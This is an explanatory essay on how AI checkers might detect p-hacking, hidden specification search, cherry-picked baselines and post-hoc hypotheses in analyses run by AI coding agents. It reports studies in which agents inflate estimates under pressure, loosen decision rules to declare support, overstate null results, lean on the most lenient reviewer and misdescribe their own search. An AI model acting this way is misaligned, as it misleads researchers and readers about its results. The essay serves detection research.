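# Catching illegitimate analytic flexibility in AI-generated empirical research

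## What illegitimate analytic flexibility is, and what a checker has to decide

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to make different defensible choices when analysing the same data, such as which observations to keep, how to code a variable, which controls to add, and which test to run. One complete set of such choices is a specification. Every empirical study needs this freedom, but it becomes illegitimate when an analyst chooses among specifications by their results and then reports the chosen one as if it had been planned from the start. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this problem in human research for decades. AI agents now carry out whole empirical analyses, and the problem occurs in their work too, which raises the question of whether another AI system can detect it.

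Suppose a researcher gives an agent a survey file and asks whether a job-training scheme raised wages, when in fact it had no effect. The agent tries two samples, two ways of coding the wage and five sets of control variables, which makes 20 specifications. Nineteen give p-values above 0.05 and one gives 0.03. The agent reports only that one and gives a sensible reason for each choice behind it. Every number in the report is correct, and anyone who reruns the final script will get the same result. But a reader who doesn't know about the other nineteen will take p = 0.03 as much stronger evidence than it is.

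### From one test to twenty

A p-value, in the informal definition that Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association, is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant when p falls below a threshold α of 0.05. If there is no effect and the test is sound, a single test crosses the threshold by luck with probability α and fails to cross it with probability 1 − α. The chance that k independent tests all fail to cross it is (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

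1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 23% for five independent tests and 64% for twenty. When there are no real effects, twenty tests produce one false positive on average (20 × 0.05), which matches the agent's single significant result.

The formula assumes independence, but the agent's specifications share most of their rows and much else, and the resulting correlation lowers the false-positive rate. If twenty specifications always gave the same answer, running all of them would be no different from running one, and the rate would be 5%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated an intermediate case in which a researcher has two outcome measures that correlate at 0.50, and tests each of them and then their average. At least one test gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three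 independent tests. For an agent with twenty overlapping specifications, 64% is best read as an upper limit.

But different kinds of freedom compound. Simmons and colleagues called the decisions that an analyst can leave open until the data are in "researcher degrees of freedom", and they simulated four common ones, none of which would look odd in a methods section. The first, choosing between two outcomes, is the case just described. Adding ten observations per group when the first test is not significant gives a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Freedom to control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, gives 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions gives 12.6%. Using all four gives 60.7%, about what the formula gives for 18 independent tests.

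Twenty is not a large number for an AI agent either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares 20 runs each of two commercial coding agents on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code delivered a median of 55 estimates per run and Codex 16. The agents reported these estimates openly, and most of the confidence intervals included zero, so a high count is not evidence of wrongdoing.

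Agents behave differently when asked for a striking result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports contained a significant p-value. The formula gives those rates for roughly 15 and 75 independent tests.

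### Four practices to catch

The best-known form is p-hacking, which Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) describe as running alternative analyses on the same dataset and selectively reporting the significant ones. They distinguish it from "file-drawering", where a researcher runs five studies and publishes the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives a hypothetical case of p-hacking with a language model as the measuring instrument. A researcher wants to show that an intervention makes people eat less, and has a model judge calorie intake from food diaries. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords it, changes the output format, adjusts the sampling temperature, and stops when the result turns significant. The result may still reproduce when others rerun the published configuration, since the researcher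 picked that configuration for giving that result.

Undisclosed specification search is a wider category than p-hacking. The analyst chooses which specification to report based on the results, but may want any kind of result, such as a large effect, a plausible sign or agreement with earlier work. For example, an agent might estimate a wage effect with twelve sets of controls, find it significant every time, and report only the largest estimate. The agent didn't need a better p-value, but its readers get an inflated estimate.

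A cherry-picked baseline is a comparison method, dataset or metric chosen because it makes the new result look good. This is mostly a machine-learning problem. An agent might tune its new classifier for fifty rounds, run the older one once on default settings, and then report only the three datasets out of eight on which the new one does better. The paper may contain no p-values, but the reported margin between the two classifiers is still misleading.

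The last practice is the post-hoc hypothesis, which Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named "hypothesizing after the results are known". In Kerr's definition, the analyst forms the hypothesis from the results, and the research report presents it as if it had come first. Those results cannot also count as a test of the hypothesis, because the analyst used them to form it. FORRT's *HARKing*, an entry in a glossary of open-research terms, gives the standard example of an analyst who finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction that predicts it.

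One run can easily combine several of these, and a checker gains little from sorting them finely. But depending on which occurred, the report omits other p-values, other estimates, other comparisons, or the original question.

In human research, such habits can go unnoticed for years. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings on eating behaviour shaped public policy for more than a decade. Investigators then found that the lab had frequently sliced, reanalysed and selectively reported its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of its papers.

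### When a single test is enough

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why a checker has to do more than count the tests in a log.

A test can be written as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the full set of analytic choices. An analyst who preregisters records the hypothesis and fixes φ before seeing the data, so the p-value keeps its standard interpretation. An analyst who goes fishing computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead run one test but choose φ after looking at the data, which makes φ a function of y and the test T(y; φ(y)). If the data had been different, the same researchers would have run a different test and found it just as reasonable.

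A p-value is the share of possible datasets, in a world with no effect, that would have produced a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the analyst would have switched tests on some of those datasets, the calculation has to account for the switching too.

Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that studies the effect of a minimum wage on employment and could look at either teenagers or adults. Suppose the two groups are independent and equally noisy, and the wage affects neither. The agent plots both, sees that teenage employment moved more, and tests only the teenagers, so the log contains one test. But the group that moved more also has the smaller p-value, so the test is significant whenever either group's would have been. At the 5% significance level, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the agent had run both tests and reported only the one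 with the smaller p-value.

In real studies the forks are more numerous and harder to notice. Gelman and Loken's example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when its wording concerns health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher can also split a seven-point party scale in several places and can keep or drop the independents. Each of these patterns would support the same hypothesis, so a researcher who sees one of them, tests it and reports it can truthfully deny fishing for a result. Forks can also be mundane. Rubin (2017), in *the garden of forking paths*, describes a researcher who drops a questionnaire item because it lowers the scale's reliability in this sample, but who would have kept it with another sample.

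Gelman and Loken respond to three objections to faulting researchers for tests they never ran. The first is that this is unfair. They admit that it looks odd, but reply that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that did not occur. The second is that the researchers would have done the same analysis whatever the data showed. Gelman and Loken find this hard to believe from researchers who could have preregistered and did not. They also point to two papers on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, and each reported a significant result using its own comparison. The third objection is that a paper should report what its authors found, expected or not. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this one, but researchers who make this argument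 give up the claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

However, choices that depend on the data do harm only if they are related to the result. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, a p-value needs no correction when the choice of analysis is statistically independent of it. For example, an agent that finds and deletes duplicate rows has not distorted the result if it would have deleted them whatever happened to the estimate.

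Whether analytic flexibility is illegitimate does not depend on intent. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because both suggest a conscious search for a significant result, and researchers who know they did not search this way conclude that their analysis is free of the problem. This makes AI agents easier to check, because a checker does not have to decide whether a language model meant to deceive anyone, only whether the results influenced the choice of analysis.

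### Where legitimate flexibility ends

Good research often involves running several analyses. Exploration turns up patterns that nobody thought to look for. Robustness checks test whether a result holds under other reasonable choices. Plans also change for good reasons, such as when an outcome variable turns out to be mostly missing. All of this is legitimate if the reader is told about it. Simmons and colleagues want researchers to explore, and ask them either to report the exploration as such or to follow it with an exact replication of whatever worked. Wasserstein and Lazar similarly write that choosing what to present based on its statistical results severely compromises interpretation "if the reader is not informed of the choice and its basis".

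Simmons and colleagues illustrate the difference between legitimate and illegitimate analytic flexibility by reporting one real experiment in two ways. In the first version, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. With a control for father's age, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth (p = 0.040). Every statement in that account is true. The full version adds that there were 34 students and a third song, and that the researchers checked their results after roughly every ten participants with no stopping rule. They had also collected about a dozen other measures, from political orientation to the square root of 100. Without the control for father's age, p was 0.33.

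The statistical test and the p-value are the same in both versions, and a script for that test would have contained no errors. Controlling for father's age is defensible, and so, usually, is each of the other choices an analyst can make. Simmons and colleagues checked how about 30 psychology articles discarded slow reaction times, and found cut-offs from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, as well as several based on percentages or standard deviations. None was necessarily wrong. The fault therefore lies in the mismatch between the analyses that were tried and those that were reported, and seldom in any single line of code. A reviewer who asks only whether each choice is reasonable will tend to pass them all.

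Disclosure lets the reader discount a p-value but does not repair it. How much researchers need to disclose is disputed. Wasserstein and Lazar ask them to disclose the number of hypotheses explored, all data-collection decisions, all analyses and all p-values, together with how they selected the ones they report. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that even a complete list of analyses is too little, because the reader also needs to know what the researchers would have done with other data. Simmons and colleagues rejected formal corrections for the number of tests because nobody can say which open decisions contributed to a given finding. Gunsilius and colleagues saw agents apply such corrections unprompted, and found that these did not restore valid tests, since the agent's choice of which analyses to count also depended on the data.

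Partial disclosure can be worse than it looks. An agent that reports three successful robustness checks and omits ten failed ones has selected its checks as well as its main result, yet its paper will seem more careful than one with no checks.

### The checker's decision

The analyst agent is the AI system that carries out and reports the analysis. It is typically a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write programs and run them. In the workflow Gunsilius and colleagues describe, a researcher puts the data in a folder and states a question, sometimes with a detailed design and sometimes with little more than a request for something interesting. The agent inspects the data, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate. Such delegation is already common in some fields. A survey by Lyttelton and colleagues from February and March 2026, cited by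 Gunsilius and colleagues, found that 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

The run record is the code, logs, intermediate outputs and session transcript that the agent leaves behind. The checker is the AI system that examines the analysis for illegitimate flexibility or other faults. It may see the whole record or only the finished paper.

A checker has to decide whether results influenced the choice of the reported analysis, and whether the report discloses this. Whether the finding is true is a separate question. A hidden search through possible analyses can land on a real effect, and an honest single test produces a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. Gelman and Loken likewise argue that the papers they criticise offer weaker evidence than claimed, but leave open whether the claims are right. A report passes if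 it fully discloses the search or if there was no search to disclose. An undisclosed search is hard to detect because a report that mentions no search looks much the same whether or not one took place.

Three rates describe how well a checker makes this decision. Recall is the share of faulty analyses that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound analyses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged analyses that are faulty. Recall alone is not very informative, since a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Precision depends on how common faulty analyses are as well as on the checker. For example, a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate might review 1,000 analyses. If 200 are faulty, it flags 160 faulty analyses and 80 sound ones, so its precision is 67%. If only 20 are faulty, it flags 16 faulty analyses and 98 sound ones, so its precision is 14%.

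False alarms are a particular danger because careful work resembles illegitimate flexibility. An agent that runs forty robustness checks and reports them all leaves a record full of alternative specifications, much as a p-hacking agent does, while an agent that glanced at a plot and ran one test leaves almost no record. A checker cannot distinguish these cases by the number of analyses, the quality of the code or the size of the p-value. They differ in how the choice of analysis depended on the results and whether the report discloses this, so the checker needs evidence of that dependence.

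## How AI agents search for results, and what traces the search leaves

Evidence that results drove an analysis can survive in the code, the log, the transcript, and the report. The code is the scripts in the agent's working folder, and the log is the output those scripts printed. The transcript covers the whole session, including the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their results, and often some of the agent's written reasoning. The report is the document the user reads.

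The transcript is the most useful of these because it preserves the order of events. If an agent fixed its sample before it had any estimates, it can't have chosen the sample to get a particular result. The final code seldom shows this order, since coding agents tend to overwrite a script as they edit it, leaving only the last version in the folder.

### From the raw data to the last model

The table takes the job-training example, where an agent looks for a wage effect that doesn't exist, through the seven stages of an analysis.

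| Stage | An illegitimate choice | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Dropping "implausible" wages because the effect appears without them | The final rule is in the code, the rejected rules only in the transcript |
| Sample | Keeping only people under 30 because their estimate is significant | The report names the sample, and the log or transcript has the estimates for other samples |
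| Variables | Switching from monthly to hourly wages after monthly wages show nothing | The code, if the unused variable is still there, and otherwise the transcript |
| Model | Adding and removing controls until p falls below 0.05 | The log and transcript, since the final script may contain one model |
| Stopping | Ending the search at the first significant result | The transcript, in the position of the reported result in the sequence |
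| Choice of result | Reporting one estimate out of twenty | The difference between the log and the report |
| Written verdict | Calling mixed estimates "support" for the hypothesis | The report, especially beside a plan written earlier |

Data cleaning is easy to overlook because reports say so little about it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, which compares Claude Code and Codex on immigration and social policy, tests how well the agents could reproduce the original 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan. Four choices about the sample appeared in neither that paper nor its supplement. They included how to treat an income value of 999,996, which stood for "no answer", and how to classify people outside the labour force on a question about self-employment. The agents made different but defensible choices across runs, and their sample sizes varied by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.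 Brady and Finnigan's archived script settled all four choices, and agents that had the script reproduced the published coefficients. The only mismatch was in one coefficient's significance stars, which the 2014 paper had misprinted.

Nothing suggests that Brady and Finnigan made these choices to get a particular result. But an agent that did so could also leave the choices out of its report, and a checker with only the report would not know that there were choices to make. Even the code is ambiguous, because a bad cleaning rule may be a plain mistake. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to use sound methods from its integrity in using them. A script that wrongly deletes 300 rows could reflect a lack of either. Whether the agent lacked integrity depends on whether it had already seen the estimate with those rows included, which the script can't show.

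The report usually describes the sample and variables the agent chose and omits the alternatives. If the agent estimated the alternatives, the log should contain them. If it only looked at a plot before choosing, as in the minimum-wage example, and never wrote down its reason, the log contains every command but nothing shows that the data influenced the choice.

The number of models is easier to recover, especially if the agent wrote a plan first. In the immigration study, each run produced a design document, and the researchers inferred from it how many models the agent intended to fit. Claude Code planned 20.3 models on average but delivered 52.9, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex planned 18.6 and delivered 17.9, though single runs ranged from 2 to 58. Human teams planned 9.8 and delivered about 1.8 times as many, mostly through robustness checks they had not documented. Departures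 from the plan are therefore too common to count as evidence of wrongdoing.

The order in which the agent fits its models is more informative. If it fits eleven insignificant models, gets a significant one and immediately starts writing, it probably stopped because of the result. If it goes on to fit thirty more, it didn't stop because of that first significant estimate, but it may still choose which of its forty-odd models to report based on their results.

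### Estimates and verdicts

An agent can also leave its estimates alone and change what it concludes from them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* distinguishes a design layer, which covers measurement, sample, model and robustness checks, from a verdict layer, in which the analyst turns the estimates into a claim about the hypothesis. In an earlier draft of the study, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues treat the decision rule that connects the two as a separate layer. Such a rule might be to conclude that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of the six estimates are negative with p below 0.05.

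To test what happens when the user wants a particular answer, the researchers ran each agent 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with an instruction to look for results that confirmed the hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. The confidence intervals overlapped for both agents. But the number of Claude Code runs that concluded in support of the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18 out of 20, while the number for Codex rose from 3 to 5.

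With only 20 runs per condition, overlapping intervals don't prove that the estimates stayed the same, and Claude Code did change its methods. Its use of ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, fell from 59.9% to 21.6% of models. Its use of clustered standard errors, which allow for similarities between respondents from the same group and often widen the confidence intervals, fell from 35.9% to 19.5%. For Codex, the share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The study takes this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, but steering would also make contrary estimates less common. So the design layer may have changed somewhat, but a rise of seven percentage points in significant estimates is far too small to explain why 16 more runs out of 20 declared support.

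The decision rule explains much of the gap. Suppose an agent estimates the effect of immigration on answers to six survey questions. Five estimates are negative, and two of those are significant. Under the four-of-six rule, the hypothesis fails. Without a rule, the agent can report the same coefficients and p-values, write that five of the six estimates point in the predicted direction, two of them significantly, and conclude that the evidence on balance supports the hypothesis.

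An agent needs a rule to turn its set of estimates into a verdict. If it chooses the rule after seeing the estimates, it can reach any verdict that some plausible-sounding rule would give, whereas with a rule fixed beforehand, the verdict can change only when the estimates change. This is Gelman and Loken's forking-paths problem, except that the agent makes the choice after the last regression.

Claude Code included an explicit decision rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral instruction and 8 of its 20 under the confirmatory instruction. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule concluded in its favour.

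The study concludes that the instruction worked mainly by leading the agent to leave rules out of its plans, but its own counts suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The agent declared support in 18 of the 20 confirmatory runs, and only 12 had no rule in the plan, so it declared support in at least six of the eight runs with a rule. Some of those rules may have been easier to satisfy, since strict counting rules like four-of-six became rarer. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10 under neutral instructions, so the agent also seems to have dropped rules between the plan and the conclusion.

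The researchers found three runs that actively loosened their standard. One introduced a new rule in its conclusion, on the grounds that 16 of its 18 main estimates had the expected sign. But all 18 came from the same surveys and would tend to share a sign even if there were no effect. Another run reported that its conclusion depended on which summary statistic it used. Its main specification called for testing a combined index, and that test was not significant, but the run relied on a count of estimates instead.

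By contrast, three of Codex's confirmatory plans and none of its neutral plans had a section setting out a decision rule. Five confirmatory runs and one neutral run used an "either-or" rule, under which a significant negative estimate for either the stock or the flow of immigrants would count as support. If there is no effect and the two tests are independent, such a rule raises the chance of a false "support" from 2.5% to 4.9%, though reviewers can at least see the rule when it appears in the plan.

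A checker that looks only at estimates would miss nearly all of this. It could rerun every regression, match every coefficient, compare their distribution with that of the neutral runs, and find little wrong. To catch the problem, it has to find the decision rule, establish that the rule came before the estimates, apply it, and compare the result with the written conclusion. If the agent never wrote a rule, the checker can show only that the estimates do not justify the conclusion. Human researchers' conclusions can also diverge from their estimates. Among the 73 research teams who first analysed these data, the share of supportive test results accounted for only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

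In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) isolated the verdict stage by holding the numbers fixed. They wrote four summaries of statistical results: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by a confounding variable, a null result from an adequate sample, and a null result from a sample too small to be conclusive. A language model interpreted each summary 30 times under each of four kinds of instruction, giving 480 responses. A second model compared each response with the correct interpretation and marked whether the factual claim had changed or only the tone.

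When instructed to look hard for positive signs, the model reported the adequate-sample null accurately in all 30 responses, but its tone shifted in 27. On the small-sample null, all 30 responses contained a factual error. Most called the result a credible null, which so small a sample could not establish, rather than claiming an effect as the instruction encouraged. Under harsh instructions, 29 of 30 responses understated the real effect. Responses on the confounded result contained no factual errors under any instruction.

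Each pattern of results was represented by one fixed summary, so these percentages measure how consistently the model treated that summary and may not carry over to other data. The experiment does show that a checker shouldn't look only for overclaimed effects. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week project in which 936 AI agents published studies of their own, and there too the agents frequently overstated null findings.

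A conclusion can also change after the analysis ends, when a model summarizes the report. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* describes research in which AI summaries of scientific work often removed hedges or strengthened causal claims. Such changes leave a trace in the differences between the report's abstract and its body, which a checker can find without the run record.

### When the user asks for it

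An agent may search for results because the user asks it to, out of habit, or because it is part of a pipeline that runs many analyses and keeps the best. An explicit request leaves the clearest trace because it appears at the top of the transcript.

But agents respond to how a request is worded as well as to what it asks for. Asher and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, analyse data from four published political-science papers with null or nearly null results. Eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. Each combination of agent, paper and prompt was run ten times, for a total of 640 sessions. Because the published estimates were all close to zero, a large significant estimate would suggest that the agent had searched for one.

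According to Balani and Panda's summary of that experiment, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and even under a direct request for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the same kind of search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices to the analyst. A simple randomised experiment leaves little to decide beyond which groups to compare, whereas an observational study requires choices about controls, comparison groups and time periods, each of which can change the estimate.

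This weakens the transcript as evidence. The transcript still records the request, but the request reads like a call for good statistical practice, and similar requests often are. A checker also has to read the report to see whether the agent gave the full range of its estimates or only the largest.

Refusals vary with wording in other kinds of misconduct too. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested 16 language models on 810 prompts about research integrity. Each scenario had an openly improper, a covertly improper and a harmless version. Across 12,960 responses, the models refused open misconduct far more reliably than covert misconduct, and did especially badly when the prompt presented the misconduct as a shortcut under pressure. The models responded to prompts but did not carry out complete analyses, so the results show how well they recognise an improper request, not how far an agent would go in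 carrying it out.

A user's opinions seem to affect an agent's analysis less than the user's instructions do. In another part of *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, the prompt told the agent to act as a researcher who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate barely moved for either agent. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which is within chance variation. By contrast, the human teams opposed to immigration produced somewhat more negative estimates than the neutral teams. An agent's transcript may therefore contain a slanted opinion that had little effect on the analysis, so a checker that flags every such opinion will raise false alarms.

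Users can also search across several sessions. Suppose a user reads the first results, opens a new session and asks for the specification that looked best. The second transcript shows the agent doing exactly what it was asked, and nothing in it looks wrong. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude this case from their method by assuming that the user wrote the prompt without regard to the data. They point out that a researcher can rerun an agent but not a human's decisions. A checker would also need the earlier sessions, and the user decides whether to hand them over.

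### When nobody asks for it

Agents also search on their own initiative. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent ran all pairwise correlations and group comparisons and first reported the strongest significant one, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). It disclosed that the analysis was exploratory and covered all pairs. But the p-value means little without the number of pairs. With ten unrelated variables, there would be 45 pairs, and about one would show a correlation that strong by chance.

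In that example the agent described its search, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, and that agents sometimes selected strongly on results while claiming not to. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when that analysis was significant. Agents also behave differently from one another. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the results looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification throughout.

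A complete log of a habitual search lists everything the agent ran, but it may not show whether a result led to the next choice. That link may appear only in the agent's written reasoning, or nowhere. If the agent wrote "this is not significant, so I'll try another sample," that is strong evidence of a search. The agent's claim that it fixed its choice in advance is much weaker evidence against one, because such claims were often wrong.

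Longer projects leave more to examine. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". This was an expert's impression from reading a finished paper that he knew an AI had written.

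The research team also spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to existing findings. It also reports that they gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, often on the basis of poor or synthetic data. A reader of the final paper learns about an abandoned direction only if the agent mentions it. Several AI review tools assessed the drafts, and R&D World reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. Anyone with the logs could see the other reviews. There were only two main runs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common these behaviors are.

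### When a pipeline keeps the best run

An agent can also analyse the data honestly, once, and still be part of a search that it has no information about. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) showed that autonomous AI analysts can reproduce, cheaply and at scale, the disagreement that arises when many human teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. They varied the model and the framing of the prompt, and each analyst built its own analysis from start to finish. Seeing the full range of answers is valuable, but anyone who can generate that range can also publish only the answers at one end of it.

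In the immigration study, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs and 3 of Codex's 20 supported the hypothesis under neutral instructions. If each run has a 10% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one of n runs does is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 50% at seven runs. With a 15% chance per run, it passes 50% at five. These rates are rough because they rest on so few runs, but an unsupervised system can easily repeat an analysis a handful of times. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) points to a Social Catalyst Lab project whose agents had written 651 complete papers without human guidance. That figure doesn't measure selective reporting at the lab, but it indicates how many papers one pipeline can produce.

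When an operator runs an agent many times and keeps one report, the chosen run's record is clean because nothing improper happened in that run. The user gave a neutral instruction, the agent followed a sensible plan, and the verdict may even match a decision rule from the plan. The selection happened outside the agent, when a script compared the finished reports or a person read twenty of them and kept one. It leaves traces in the other reports, the pipeline's code and logs, and perhaps the bill for computing time. If the operator deletes the other runs and passes on only the chosen run's folder, nothing in that folder will reveal the search.

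## How models may learn questionable research norms from the published literature

Like the folder of a hand-picked run, a published paper usually leaves out the specifications that the researchers discarded. It describes the one they chose and gives reasons for it. Language models are trained on large numbers of such papers and may learn this practice along with the findings. A checker built on such a model could then pass a report that hides a search through specifications, because the report looks like a normal paper.

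In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next words in a vast collection of documents, many of them empirical papers. A paper that reports dropping everyone who finished the survey in under two minutes usually gives a reason, then reports a significant result. The model can learn from many such passages which reasons researchers accept for a choice like this, and to expect significance. It doesn't learn about any other cut-offs the researchers tried but didn't report.

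The same collection contains the methodological literature, in which Simmons and colleagues, Gelman and Loken, and many others name these practices and explain the damage they do. But this criticism is mostly in different documents from the analyses it applies to, and few p-hacked papers are labeled as such.

If this account is right, we would expect a model to condemn a questionable practice when a prompt names it, but accept the same practice when ordinary analytic prose describes it without naming it. We would also expect the model to be more lenient in fields where researchers are.

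The published literature makes positive results look normal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal commits to publication whatever the outcome. Results were positive in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. If both kinds of paper test equally plausible hypotheses, 100 typical studies would give 44 positive results and 56 negative ones. To reach 96% positive, about 54 of the 56 negative studies must have gone unpublished, or about 52 must have turned positive during analysis and writing, or some of both. The assumption may be wrong, since researchers might save their riskier ideas for Registered Reports. But a model trained only on the standard papers can't distinguish between negative results that went unpublished and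 those that were turned positive.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) describes the distortion in a published literature as a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. Chauhan puts the gap for psychology at 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%). The 36% comes from an attempt to replicate 100 studies, and it is a rough figure because one failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false. Chauhan also argues that AI research systems widen the gap by a factor of about 2.18 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) as they retrieve papers, write summaries and review drafts. Chauhan assumed these multipliers based on related findings, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

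### How common the practices are in human research

If negative results are missing from the published literature, a model trained on it would learn to expect significant results. It would learn to accept p-hacking only if the papers it was trained on contained a good deal of it.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 psychologists at American universities whether they had ever used ten questionable practices. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (*Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists*, 2017) put the same questions to members of the Italian Association of Psychology, and 277 responded. The table gives some of the results. Its last column covers Italian psychologists who had not used the practice.

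| Practice | Admitted it, US | Admitted it, Italy | Other Italians who called it indefensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all outcome measures | 63% | 48% | 59% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 56% | 53% | 28% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38% | 40% | 70% |
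| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27% | 37% | 70% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 99% |

About nine in ten of those who finished either survey admitted to at least one of the ten practices, but the question was whether they had *ever* done so. Fiedler and Schwarz, who ran a similar survey in Germany, objected that this is a poor measure of how often the practices occur in research. According to Agnoli and colleagues, they instead multiplied the share of researchers who had used a practice by the rate at which those researchers repeated it across their studies. If 40% of researchers have at some point excluded data after seeing the results, and they do it in one study out of ten, the practice affects 4% of studies. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* notes that the admission rate can also understate how often the practices occur, because someone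 who admits to a practice once may have used it many times. A later cross-national survey, *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, reports widespread involvement in questionable practices across all fields of research, but not systematic use.

This dispute matters for the hypothesis because a language model is trained on papers, and a practice that most psychologists have tried once could still be rare in them.

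The distribution of published p-values can show signs of p-hacking. For *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) used a program to collect p-values from all the open-access papers in PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research. All p-values are equally likely when there is no effect, and smaller ones are more likely when there is one. Either way, p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 should be no more common than those between 0.04 and 0.045. An analyst who keeps adjusting a model until p drops below 0.05 will often stop just under that threshold, which adds p-values to the upper interval.

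Across 14 disciplines, the upper interval contained 54.6% of the p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, a surplus of about nine per 100 over the lower interval. In the medical and health sciences, there were 1,785 values in the upper interval and 1,477 in the lower, and in psychology there were 50 and 29. Most of the significant p-values were much smaller than 0.04. Head and colleagues concluded that p-hacking is widespread but that its effect is probably weak compared with the real effects under study.

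The size of the surplus is a poor guide to the amount of p-hacking. Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking*, simulated a researcher who measures several outcomes and reports only the significant ones. When the outcomes were uncorrelated, no surplus appeared below 0.05, because each p-value that was significant by chance was as likely to fall near 0.01 as near 0.04. *Tempest in a teacup*, a study of p-hacking in organizational research, raises the problem of rounding. A reported p-value of 0.04 could have been rounded from anything between 0.035 and 0.045, so it can't be assigned to an interval with confidence. *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)* tested whether the result was robust, using the same collection of more than two million p-values.

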